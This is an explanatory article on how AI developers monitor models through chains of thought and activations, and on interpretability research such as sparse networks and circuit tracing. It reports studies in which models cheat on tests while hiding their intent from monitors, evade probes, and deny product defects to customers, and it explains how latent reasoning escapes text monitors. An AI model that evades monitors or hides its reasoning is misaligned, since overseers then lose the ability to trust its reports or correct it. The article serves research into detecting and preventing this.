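OpenAI's monitoring of Astra depends on text, because its full-context production monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions. The company's system card describes the model's alignment as the main protection against misaligned behavior and monitoring as an additional layer. But part of the evidence for that alignment comes from monitors that read the chain of thought, so that evidence weakens if the chain of thought becomes harder to monitor. Jakub Pachocki acknowledges in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI is gradually becoming less able to rely on chain-of-thought monitoring.

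OpenAI is investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to CoT monitoring, but does not claim to use it for Astra. It is also studying whether it can reverse the rise in CoT controllability, and is testing defenses against misbehavior that needs no written reasoning. In addition, it is looking for ways to train models to be easier to monitor without teaching them to hide things. OpenAI says it is uncertain whether these efforts will succeed.

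Google DeepMind's interpretability team had changed direction a year before Anthropic's announcement. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda described a move from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where researchers can measure progress on practical tasks. In a companion post, Google DeepMind proposes using probes as the first layer of monitoring for scheming, deception and sabotage. AI agents with interpretability tools could then investigate the flagged cases and rule out false alarms. These agents would be too expensive to run often, but cheaper than human investigators.

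The post gives the example of a model that inserts a security flaw into important monitoring code. Developers would need to know whether it did so maliciously or by mistake, because the right response depends on which it was. Google DeepMind thinks interpretability is better suited to gathering evidence about one such action than to proving that a model is safe in general. It also wants interpretability researchers to help keep chains of thought monitorable by developing better measures of monitorability and studying what could damage it.

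| Developer | Reported in use | Planned or under study |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Probes for cyber misuse in Gemini | Probes for deception and sabotage, AI investigators |
| Anthropic | Text monitors for agents, cyber classifiers, interpretability in audits and investigations | Wider white-box monitoring, offline monitors that are harder to persuade |
| OpenAI | Monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions | Activation monitoring, training for monitorability |

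Nearly everything in the table relies on the developers' own accounts. Kramár and colleagues published their probe designs and error rates, but outsiders can't check how well the probes work on Gemini's real traffic. Lindsey's claim about Mythos 5.2 relies on Anthropic's system card. Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can judge the model's written reasoning, but repeating the NLA analysis would require the model's activations. Anthropic has also agreed to an independent investigation by METR, initially for eight weeks, with access to additional transcripts and to employees.

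## How training and architecture change what each record shows

OpenAI wants to train models to be easier to monitor without teaching them to hide things. An obvious method, deducting points whenever a monitor raises an alarm during training, can ruin the monitor, whether it reads text or activations.

### When the monitor becomes part of the reward

Suppose a coding agent earns 10 points for passing its tests and loses 5 if a CoT monitor flags its reasoning. The task is hard, so an honest attempt succeeds only 20% of the time and earns 2 points on average. Cheating always passes the tests. It earns 5 points if the agent writes down its plan to cheat, because the monitor flags it, and 10 if the agent doesn't, so reinforcement learning favors cheating without writing the plan down.

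A penalty of 20 would make open cheating worse than honest work, but silent cheating would still earn 10. The larger penalty helps only if the agent never tries the silent version, because training can't reward behavior the agent hasn't tried. Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in 2025 that a model trained against a monitor that reads its chain of thought can learn to hide its intent while it keeps misbehaving.

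A probe has the same problem. In the earlier two-dimensional example, a cheating run with the activation (4, 2) scored 14, well above the threshold of 9. If training moves that activation to (2, 2), the score falls to 8 and the probe no longer flags the run, but the agent may still be cheating. Real activations have thousands of dimensions, so a model can carry the same information in many other directions. Rohan Gupta and Erik Jenner found in 2025 that reinforcement learning can teach models to evade some kinds of probe.

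Developers can also put training pressure on the reasoning text by accident. OpenAI's policy is to avoid grading chains of thought during reinforcement learning, but it unintentionally graded them while training several models, including GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern about deploying these models that the accident would otherwise have caused. At least one developer of open-weight models has graded the chain of thought heavily on purpose, and had to keep recalibrating the grader because the model exploited the grader's preference for longer text.

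Leaving the reasoning text ungraded during training doesn't fully prevent a model from obscuring its reasoning. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) cite evidence in *Monitorability Is Trainable* that rewarding only a model's outputs can have this effect, and that the effect can carry over to new tasks. Their earlier paper, *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, also found obscured reasoning in models whose training put no pressure on the chain of thought.

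A developer who keeps either the reasoning text or the activations out of training can use that record to check the other. If training penalizes suspicious reasoning text, a probe not used in training can help show whether the model stopped misbehaving or only stopped writing about it. If training penalizes the model for triggering a probe, the developer can look for the same misbehavior in reasoning text that training didn't grade. The check isn't fully independent, because both records come from the same weights, and training that changes one can also change the other.

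A check can also stop being informative if a developer keeps discarding the models that fail it. Suppose half of all training runs produce a model that cheats, and a probe misses 30% of the cheaters but never flags an honest model. The developer discards every model the probe flags and keeps the first that passes. The chance that this model cheats is 0.15 / 0.65, or about 23%, down from 50%. But running the probe on it again would reveal nothing more, because if it does cheat, it is one of the cheaters the probe misses.

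### How ordinary development affects the text

Korbak and colleagues asked developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, published on November 10, 2026, examines decisions about pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and the use of model-generated data. According to Inc. Russia, it covers models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. Its two proxies for monitorability are no-CoT capability, which is what a model can solve without writing any reasoning, and CoT controllability, which CoT-Control measures.

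Better pretraining increases no-CoT capability. The study measures the quality of a base model, meaning a model that has only been through pretraining, by its perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−average log-probability of each actual next token).

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/10 has a perplexity of 10. OpenAI found that models with lower perplexity reason better without a chain of thought. This makes sense because a base model makes each prediction in a single forward pass, so better predictions may require more computation within the pass. Some architectural changes also improve reasoning without a chain of thought.

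Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase CoT controllability. Consistent with the effect of data, METR fine-tuned open-weight reasoning models on examples of reasoning that followed instructions from one benchmark, ReasonIF, and found that they also became meaningfully better at following the different instructions in CoT-Control. A developer could therefore increase controllability unintentionally by training on other models' text if it contains similar examples.

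The result for reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with earlier evidence. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought*, the paper that introduced CoT-Control, found that controllability fell as models received more reinforcement learning. One possible explanation for the difference is that the effect depends on what the training rewards. For example, training that encourages long reasoning might reduce control, since long chains are harder to control, while training that rewards short reasoning might increase it.

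OpenAI calls the two measures imperfect proxies for monitorability. According to Inc. Russia, one reason is that models with more control over their reasoning were no better at evading monitors in some tests. Both proxies also measure what a model can do, and a model that could leave reasoning out of its text may still include it.

No-CoT capability is also hard to measure. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (Schulz, 2025) describes errors in both directions. If researchers block the chain of thought but let the model write a long answer, it can reason in the answer, and the test will overestimate what it can do silently. The test may underestimate that ability if the model deliberately does badly, or if it would have done better with meaningless filler tokens, which give it more positions to compute in parallel.

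These errors matter because Schulz wants to use such tests in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer would show that the model can't do something dangerous without a chain of thought, and that if it used one, a monitor would notice the reasoning. Greater no-CoT capability weakens the first claim, and greater controllability may weaken the second.

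Models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning (no-CoT) has risen faster than some researchers expected. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* estimates that Astra has a 50% chance of solving tasks this way that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The earlier forecast it updates, based on data up to April 2026, predicted just over 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. The new estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all the test problems, and its full range is 8 minutes to an hour.

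Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* reports that in OpenAI's tests, some of Astra's successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. A monitor that reads only the chain of thought would have nothing to read in these cases, but one that reads actions could still follow the attacks. The tool calls are also text that the model wrote, and it can build on their results, so these attacks don't show that Astra did all the work in a single forward pass.

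The study concludes that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent. This is consistent with OpenAI's finding, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, that the next release, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

### Reasoning in vectors

A more drastic change is to let the model reason without text. Shibo Hao and colleagues introduced a well-known method for this, Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), in December 2024. It works as follows:

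1. The model reads the question as ordinary tokens.
2. At the last position, the software takes the vector from the final layer but doesn't use it to choose a token.
3. It feeds this vector into the first layer at the next position, where a token's embedding would normally go.
4. It repeats this for a set number of positions, then lets the model write its answer in text.

The researchers trained the model on problems with written solutions, replacing more of the written steps with vectors at each stage.

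With Coconut, long reasoning no longer has to pass through text. In the imaginary 60-layer model, a computation can return from the top layer to the bottom as a whole vector instead of a sampled token. If the model produces 1,000 such vectors, it can do up to 60,000 layers of serial work, as much as with 1,000 written tokens, without writing any text for a CoT monitor to read.

Depth-recurrent models, also called looped transformers, instead run some of the same layers several times before producing a token. Suppose the 60-layer model runs its first 10 layers once, its middle 40 layers ten times and its last 10 layers once. Each token gets 10 + 400 + 10 = 420 layers of serial work. A problem that needs 400 layers of serial work would take the ordinary model at least seven forward passes, with six sampled tokens between them, but the looped model could solve it before writing anything.

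If a model loops a fixed number of times, the computation per token is still limited, and a long enough problem still has to pass through text, unless loops at one position can also use the results of later loops at earlier positions. Coconut has no such limit, because each extra vector adds another 60 layers.

The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that the technique behind Astra's better performance would also make the model reveal less of its thinking. The commentary *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* attributes the worrying results in the model's system card partly to gains in capability and suggests several possible causes for the rest. If Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's depth, as Pachocki says, looping has raised the limit on how much serial computation the model can do without writing text, but hasn't removed it. The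 higher limit could still be harmful, because OpenAI's own study found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without text.

### Decoding latent reasoning

Latent reasoning would be less worrying if people could translate the vectors. Hao and colleagues tried the simplest method, scoring a latent vector against the vocabulary as if the model were about to write a token. In one problem, a person runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the model has to find the total distance. The first vector gave high scores to "180" and "9", the results of two possible first steps, 3 × 60 and 3 × 3. The vector may therefore have represented both steps at once, whereas a written chain of thought could only have started with one.

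Later attempts have had mixed results. In 2025, Wenquan Lu and colleagues applied similar methods to Huginn-3.5B, a depth-recurrent model, while it solved arithmetic problems. They found little evidence of readable intermediate steps, and what they could read depended heavily on the layer and the decoding method. In December 2025, Bartosz Cywiński and colleagues, including Nanda, had more success with a small latent-reasoning model, finding the intermediate results of three-step math problems in specific vectors. But researchers know what intermediate results to expect in such problems, and they wouldn't know what to expect in an agent's unwritten plan.

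Schulz would accept a latent-reasoning model in a safety case if another system could translate its vectors into text that a monitor can follow. Such a translator would have the same problems as NLAs, which often invent details and can miss what the model represents. It would also be harder to check, because the model wouldn't have written any reasoning to compare with the translation.

### The proposal to ban recurrence

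At a workshop on CoT monitoring in July 2026, some participants called for a ban on recurrent architectures. They wanted models to do as much of their thinking as possible in text, and recurrence allows open-ended computation that produces no tokens.

An interpretability researcher who attended objected that the ban would protect something no model has. Even an ordinary transformer's tokens reveal only part of the great deal of computation it does in each forward pass. The researcher argued that developers will have to understand models' internal states anyway, so they should invest in better tools for doing so. The researcher admitted having a stake in the matter and had little confidence that existing tools would be enough.

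A ban wouldn't make the written record complete, as the objection says, but the serial-depth argument requires only a limit on how much sequential work a model can do between readable tokens. A ban would help keep that limit low, which would be of some use while activation monitors are still so unreliable. But it would be imprecise, because it would treat a model that loops a few layers twice the same as one that reasons through thousands of vectors, and it would allow an ordinary transformer with ten times as many layers. A cap on opaque serial depth would be closer to what the advocates want.

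Developers would also give up any performance gained from recurrence, while a competitor might keep it. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* therefore proposes looking for designs that move more of a model's thinking into text while remaining competitive with latent reasoning.

### Rewarding text that predicts the output

Even if reasoning stays in text, training can make the text less informative. Anwar and colleagues try to repair this with an extra stage of training that rewards mutual information between the chain of thought and the output. Mutual information is how much the uncertainty about one thing falls when someone learns the other. For a prompt X, a chain of thought Z and an output O, it is

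I(O; Z | X) = H(O | X) − H(O | X, Z),

where H is uncertainty in bits. Suppose an agent given a certain prompt cheats in half of its runs. Without the reasoning, an observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether it will cheat. If the agent writes the same bland text in every run, reading it doesn't help, and the mutual information is 0. If one kind of text always comes before cheating and another always comes before honest work, it is 1 bit. If each kind predicts the outcome correctly 90% of the time, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, and the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

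*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* shows how a model's reasoning text can contradict its answer. The researchers trained a model on math problems with a flawed grader that accepted any negative number, and also rewarded it for satisfying a CoT monitor. On a problem about a snowball, the model wrote ordinary-looking reasoning that ended in 1/2, then answered −50. The monitor classified the reasoning as genuine. With an added reward for mutual information, the model reasoned to 1/2 and answered 1/2. The correct answer was 1/5, so the model was still wrong, but its text now matched its output.

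High mutual information between a chain of thought and the output doesn't guarantee that a monitor will detect the behavior it is meant to detect. Suppose an agent's code can be honest or a cheat and can use either of two variable names, with all four combinations equally likely. A chain of thought that reveals only the variable name has 1 bit of mutual information with the output, but none of it is about cheating. The chain of thought may also contain information about cheating in a form the monitor can't read.

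To calculate the reward, the training program samples several chains of thought for the same prompt. It then measures how much more likely each output is after its own chain of thought than it is on average across all of them:

reward = (1 / output length) × log [ P(output | own reasoning) / average P(output | each sampled reasoning) ].

For example, suppose a 10-token output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.2 after the only other sample. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(1.6) / 10, or about 0.047. If the output is equally likely after both, the reward is 0. Anwar and colleagues concentrate training on the least informative 75% of chains because they want to improve the bad cases, not just the average.

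A model could earn this reward with a private code, such as starting every chain that leads to cheating with "certainly" and every other chain with "sure". The researchers therefore penalize the model for changing how likely each output is after a given text. The original model didn't treat "certainly" as a sign that it would cheat, so giving the word this meaning incurs the penalty, though a code is still possible.

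The method needs no labels for good and bad behavior. It also needs no monitor, because the reward comes entirely from the model's own probabilities. A particular monitor's weaknesses therefore can't shape the training, and developers can use any monitor afterwards as a fairer test of the result. By contrast, *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) trains the model on a monitor's verdicts. The model gets 4 points when it shows the target behavior and the monitor detects it, loses 2 when the monitor is wrong, and gets 0 when the monitor correctly finds nothing. The model can so earn more by misbehaving openly than by behaving well, and it gets no separate reward for accuracy.

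### Repairing three degraded models

Anwar and colleagues tested their method on three models whose chains of thought had become less informative in different ways.

The first was GPT-OSS-120B, which had been trained to shorten its reasoning. The score for its reasoning text combined the coverage and legibility measures of Emmons and colleagues. On difficult science questions, the shortening had reduced the score from 3.79 to 3.48 out of 4. The repair recovered 56% of this loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition math, which the repair training didn't include, it recovered only 24% of the loss.

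A version of Qwen2.5-7B had learned to pass visible coding tests by cheating while evading a CoT monitor. A version of GPT-OSS-120B had learned to deny product defects to customers, and exposure to synthetic documents describing a monitor and the threat of a shutdown had made its reasoning about the denials less legible. The table shows how often each model misbehaved before and after the repair, and how much of the misbehavior a CoT monitor caught.

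| Model | Misbehavior before | Misbehavior after | Share caught before | Share caught after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, cheating on tests | 86.3% | 26.6% | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, denying defects | 55.6% | 24.5% | 39.5% | 93.1% |

Multiplying these averages gives a rough estimate of how much misbehavior went undetected. Undetected cheating fell from about 85% of the coding model's runs to 17%, and undetected denials from about 34% of the other model's runs to 2%. Much of the improvement came from the models misbehaving less. Training mainly made the coding model write the kind of reasoning that already led to correct code.

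Without the penalty against changing the meaning of the text, the monitor caught more of the coding model's cheating (54.5%), and the customer-service model stopped denying defects altogether. But the monitor also flagged 20.1% of the coding model's harmless solutions, compared with 3.9% with the penalty, and the coding model solved fewer problems correctly.

### Effects on text monitors and probes

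Anwar and colleagues also applied the method to models that nobody had deliberately degraded. They trained a small DeepSeek model separately on three sets of harmful requests, then tried to predict from part of its reasoning whether it would give a safe answer. Two language models predicted from the text, and a linear probe predicted from the activation at its last token. The table shows balanced accuracy before and after training, where 50% is chance.

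| Benchmark | GPT-4.1-nano, text | Qwen3.5-35B, text | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 60.5% → 70.2% | 63.8% → 74.6% | 71.4% → 80.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 64.1% → 67.4% | 68.1% → 73.4% | 74.1% → 77.1% |
| SORRY-Bench | 61.3% → 66.1% | 64.5% → 69.8% | 68.5% → 73.6% |

Training on the text therefore made the activations more informative too. The probe did best before and after training, but its lead over the better text monitor shrank from 4.0–7.6 percentage points to 3.7–5.6. The study didn't combine the text monitors with the probe, so it doesn't show whether they missed the same cases.

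Monitoring can get easier just because the model writes more. On ethical questions with a hint, the average chain of thought grew from 35 to 78 sentences. The share of chains with at least one passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the uncertainty ranges overlap, and such passages made up a smaller part of the text. Longer chains also take more compute, so a developer under pressure to save it might shorten them again. The researchers found no meaningful increase in chain-of-thought controllability on science questions after accounting for length.

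All of these models are small or deliberately altered. Nobody has shown that the repair works on a frontier agent that became hard to monitor without such alteration, or that it would survive further training. The repair also rewards only information that helps predict the model's output. If a model would give the same answer with or without a user's hint, mentioning the hint doesn't make the answer easier to predict, so it earns no extra reward. The same is true of mentioning a suspicion that it is being tested, if the suspicion doesn't change what the model does in that run.

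## Training sparse networks whose circuits are small enough to read

Training can also aim to make the activations easier to read. Probes, SAEs and NLAs all start from a finished network, in which a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. Some researchers instead try to reduce this overlap during training by forcing most of the network's weights to be zero.

Suppose a network has to track whether the current token is inside a quoted string. An ordinary network can spread this fact over 50 neurons that also have other uses, because later neurons can take input from all 50. If a later neuron can take only four inputs, training favors storing the fact in one place. The behavior also becomes easier to trace, since each neuron has few inputs and outputs to check.

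A network can be sparse in its weights or its activations. In a weight-sparse network, most connections between neurons are missing, whatever the input. An activation-sparse network has these connections, but only a few of its neurons are active at each token.

### Holding most weights at zero

The main work on sparse weights comes from OpenAI. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code. Each training step has two parts:

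1. The optimizer adjusts all the weights, as in ordinary training.
2. In each weight matrix, the program keeps a fixed number of weights, those furthest from zero, and sets the rest to zero.

For example, if the weights are 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and −0.7 and the program keeps half of them, the result is 0.9, 0, 0 and −0.7. The optimizer still computes an update for each zeroed weight, so a zeroed weight can replace one of the kept weights if the update makes it larger in magnitude.

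Training starts with all the weights and gradually reduces the number kept, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also zeroed about three-quarters of the activations at each point, which helped a little more, but zeroing many more made the results worse.

### Finding the part that does a task

The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the model that could do it, which they call a circuit.

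To find the circuit, the researchers gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron, an attention channel, or a place where a layer reads one value from the residual stream or writes one to it. Switching a node off freezes its activation at its average over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. An optimizer then searched for settings that left few nodes on while keeping the loss low. The target loss was 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right continuation a probability of about 86% (e⁻⁰·¹⁵).

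A circuit's size is the number of nonzero weights, or edges, between its nodes. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of an ordinary dense model that predicted code equally well. Gao and colleagues also ran the reverse test, switching off only the circuit. This severely damaged performance on the task, so those nodes were necessary for it.

### Closing a quotation mark

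In one task, the code opens a string with a single or double quotation mark, and the model has to close it with the same kind. The circuit works in two steps:

1. The first feed-forward network computes two values at the opening mark. One, the quote detector, is positive for either kind of mark. The other, the quote type, is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the quote detector to find the opening mark and copies the quote type from there. A positive value raises the probability of a double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single mark.

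Suppose the detector's value is 8 at the opening mark and 0 at four other tokens. If the head's attention scores equal these values, the opening mark gets a weight of e⁸ / (e⁸ + 4), or more than 99.8%. If the quote type there is +1, the head writes almost exactly +1 at the end of the string.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components have 41 edges to the rest of the network, so most of their connections are for something else. Only some of the nodes keep the same meaning across all the training data.

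The best evidence that such an explanation is right comes from another task, where it predicted a failure that nobody had used to find the circuit. In this task, the model has to close a list with one bracket or two. The circuit marks each opening bracket, averages the marks over all the tokens so far and checks whether the average is high enough for a nested list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, while one gives 0.1. But two brackets in 100 tokens give only 0.02, so the model should treat a long nested list as flat. The researchers tested the full, unpruned model, and it did fail on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake.

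The researchers chose three circuits that looked simple and worked them out by hand, which took about a day for each. The bracket circuit's six channels had 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the researchers doubted that anyone could have traced the circuit without examples of the task.

### Capability, size and compute

Making a model of a given size sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Making the model larger while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both, since there are more places to put those weights and fewer connections per neuron. Training for longer improved predictions but generally made the circuits larger.

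Making the models larger has helped only up to a point. Gao and colleagues found it hard to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still describes this as a challenge. By comparison, the largest model in the monitoring study by Oldfield and colleagues has 32 billion parameters.

The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered zeros break up the blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the more flexible units that can handle scattered weights efficiently. The training method also computes updates for all the weights it is about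 to set to zero.

Better software could narrow the efficiency gap, but Gao and colleagues don't expect sparse models ever to match dense ones, and they consider it infeasible to train a frontier model this way. In the post *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, one of them calls the inefficiency "a terrible cost" and says that having to train a new model is also a downside. The researchers accept the inefficiency because training this way guarantees that the connections between units are sparse.

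### Bridges to existing models

Even if frontier models have to stay dense, a sparse model could help explain one. Gao and colleagues took a dense model that was already trained, trained a sparse model alongside it, and connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and each feed-forward network. Each bridge has an encoder, which turns the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which does the reverse.

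Training compares the translated activations with the real ones. It also uses mixed runs, in which one model computes the first few layers, a bridge translates the resulting activations, and the other model computes the remaining layers. The output of a mixed run should match the dense model's own output. This pushes the sparse model to compute roughly the same thing as the dense one at each layer.

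The researchers tested the bridges on a dense model with four layers. They gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark, then changed the sparse model's value for quote type from double to single. When they used the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, it became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. The effect was weaker in a second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon.

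These tests show that a readable value in the sparse model corresponds to a direction that affects the dense model's output, but not that the dense model follows the same steps.

Making part of a finished model sparse takes less compute than training a sparse model from scratch. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) describes further training that removes most attention connections while keeping the loss at its original level. Afterward, the computation for a task was concentrated in a few attention heads. However, the study mostly covers attention, and much of what makes models hard to read is in the feed-forward networks.

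Special training may also be less necessary than it seems. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that the feed-forward neurons of ordinary language models form a set of features as sparse as an SAE's dictionary, and they traced circuits through those neurons directly. This suggests that researchers may not need an added tool to find usable units, but the neurons aren't necessarily as easy to understand as the quote detector.

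### When the small circuit is the wrong one

In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the OpenAI experiment with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. On two of three tasks, the sparse models again had smaller circuits than the dense one. On the third, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models did, and by a smaller margin.

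Drori then tested whether the pruned circuits matched what the full models were doing. One test used a nonsense task, in which the right next word was "when" after a sentence about a girl and "is" after a sentence about a boy. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "she" or "he", needed about 10 nodes. If pruning can find a small circuit for a task no model has learned, a small circuit alone is weak evidence that the model uses it.

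Another test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where the next word should be "him", referring to Leo. In all the sentences used for pruning, one name was male and the other female, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's. The full model was right 81% of the time when both names had the same gender, so it can't have been relying on the second rule. But many of the 77 successful pruning runs produced a circuit that followed the second rule and almost always failed when the names had the same gender.

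A researcher who replied to the post suggested that this happens because pruning has many nodes to choose from and can switch off important ones whose effects happen to cancel out. The remaining circuit then gives the right answer for the wrong reasons. A stricter method would let an adversary choose which unselected nodes to switch off, so that a circuit passes only if it works in the worst case.

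Drori blames the pruning and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself. These experiments also set switched-off nodes to zero instead of their average, which gave smaller circuits but may have made them less faithful. The bracket result from Gao and colleagues is less open to this criticism because the prediction held for the full model.

Even with a sound extraction method, a comparison between circuits can depend on small choices. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained dense and sparse versions of a 416-million-parameter transformer to write steps of simple logical proofs. When they picked each model's ten most important attention heads by a fixed rule, the dense and sparse models seemed to share many of them. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when they broke the ties at random.

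Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied when each individual weight matters instead of studying circuits. They set one weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule describing those places, such as "the token is *import* or *from*".

To test the rule on new text, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the damage and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. The table shows the share of nonzero weights with a rule that passed reliably.

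| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model, Python code | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model, stories | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model, stories | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, dense, general text | 0.4% |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture and training text. Their results support sparse training and don't depend on the disputed pruning method. But even in the best model, more than four-fifths of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes, and few use context beyond two or three neighboring tokens. The researchers note that their rules can't express ideas such as whether a phrase refers to a person, so some of the remaining weights may have a simple meaning that the test can't capture.

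### Keeping most neurons quiet

Attempts to make activations sparse are older. Anthropic's Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the function that feed-forward neurons apply to their inputs. Their version, SoLU, makes the neurons in a layer compete:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x),

where softmax turns the layer's values into shares that add up to 1. If one neuron has the value 4 and three others have 0, the first keeps a value of about 3.8. If all four have the value 1, each falls to 0.25. The function therefore favors concepts that have a neuron to themselves over concepts spread across several.

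In blinded tests, the SoLU activation function raised the share of neurons for which a person could quickly find a clear explanation from 35% to 60%, though the gain was smaller in the largest models. SoLU alone made models perform like ordinary ones 30% to 50% smaller. Normalizing its output, by subtracting the layer's average and dividing by its standard deviation, restored the performance.

The normalization also let concepts spread across several neurons again. Suppose a concept gives four neurons the values (1, 1, 0, 0). SoLU shrinks them to about (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0), so the concept looks faint to anyone reading the neurons at that point. Normalizing those values gives (1, 1, −1, −1), the same result as normalizing the original ones, so the later layers receive the concept at full strength. Elhage and colleagues concluded that SoLU had made some features easier to read and may have hidden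 others, but they still considered it an improvement.

A stricter rule sets the weaker neurons to exactly zero, and rescaling cannot make them nonzero again. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, allowing at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each feed-forward network to be active at a token. To score a neuron, they had GPT-4o-mini describe the texts that activate it most, then use the description to predict whether the neuron would be active in 20 new examples. These predictions were right 86.6% of the time, compared with 60.5% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. They also traced 15 next-word predictions. In 14 of them, 50 or fewer neurons were enough to reproduce the prediction almost fully, and the median was 12.

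The sparse model needed feed-forward networks eight times as wide as the dense model's to reach the same loss. Korznikov and colleagues are optimistic about larger models because, among their sparse models, cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 takes only about 2.3 times the width. This estimate leaves out the extra width needed to go from a dense model to a sparse one.

### Splitting the network into experts

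Developers can already widen a network without using all of it on every token by building a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Together, the experts act like one very wide feed-forward network in which most neurons are inactive.

In *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) first tested on chess whether width helps interpretability. They trained small language models on written game records, where the true position on the board is known. For each fact about the board, they found the neuron that identified it best and measured its accuracy with an F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification. A wide model averaged 0.53. A narrower model and its SAE, which together had about as many parameters, averaged 0.45. Sparser activations usually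 raised the score too, but the sparsest setting was not always the best.

Their mixture-of-experts design, MoE-X, applies both lessons. Each expert uses ReLU, which sets many of its neurons to zero, and routing favors the experts estimated to have the fewest active neurons. Yang and colleagues report that MoE-X predicts text better than GPT-2 and is easier to interpret than SAE-based alternatives. The 0.53 figure comes from the earlier test of an ordinary wide network, not from MoE-X. A related design, Monet, also uses experts to give neurons single meanings. Yang and colleagues say earlier work of this kind had observed the effect but not explained it well.

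Experts may make a model easier to read even when developers add them only to save compute. In *The Expert Strikes Back* (2026), probes limited to one neuron often identified a concept almost perfectly in mixture-of-experts models, while probes of dense models usually needed many. Korznikov and colleagues, however, describe the neurons in ordinary experts as having mixed meanings. Both could be right, because a neuron can identify a concept well in a test and also respond to things the test doesn't include.

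### Relevance to detecting an agent's intent

When leogao (2025) announced the weight-sparse models on a forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, asked how the method would scale. He pointed out that the circuitry for an AI's high-level goals and principles would presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues expect that explanations of complex behavior would be extremely large and that people might need AI systems to interpret them. They also accept that capable models may do some things in ways that can't be described simply.

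Besides size, another obstacle is getting labeled examples. For the quotation task, researchers could write pairs of prompts that differ only in the opening mark, and they knew the right answer to each. To find a circuit for deception, they would need cases where they know the agent is deceiving someone. Deception probes need the same kind of labels.

They would also have to choose cases that separate the possible motives. Suppose an agent reports its results honestly only when it expects someone to check them, and every example used for pruning includes such a check. A circuit that always reports honestly would do as well on these examples as one that reports honestly only under supervision. Pruning could therefore return the first circuit even though the agent uses the second. Pruning made a similar error in Drori's test, where it returned the wrong rule about names.

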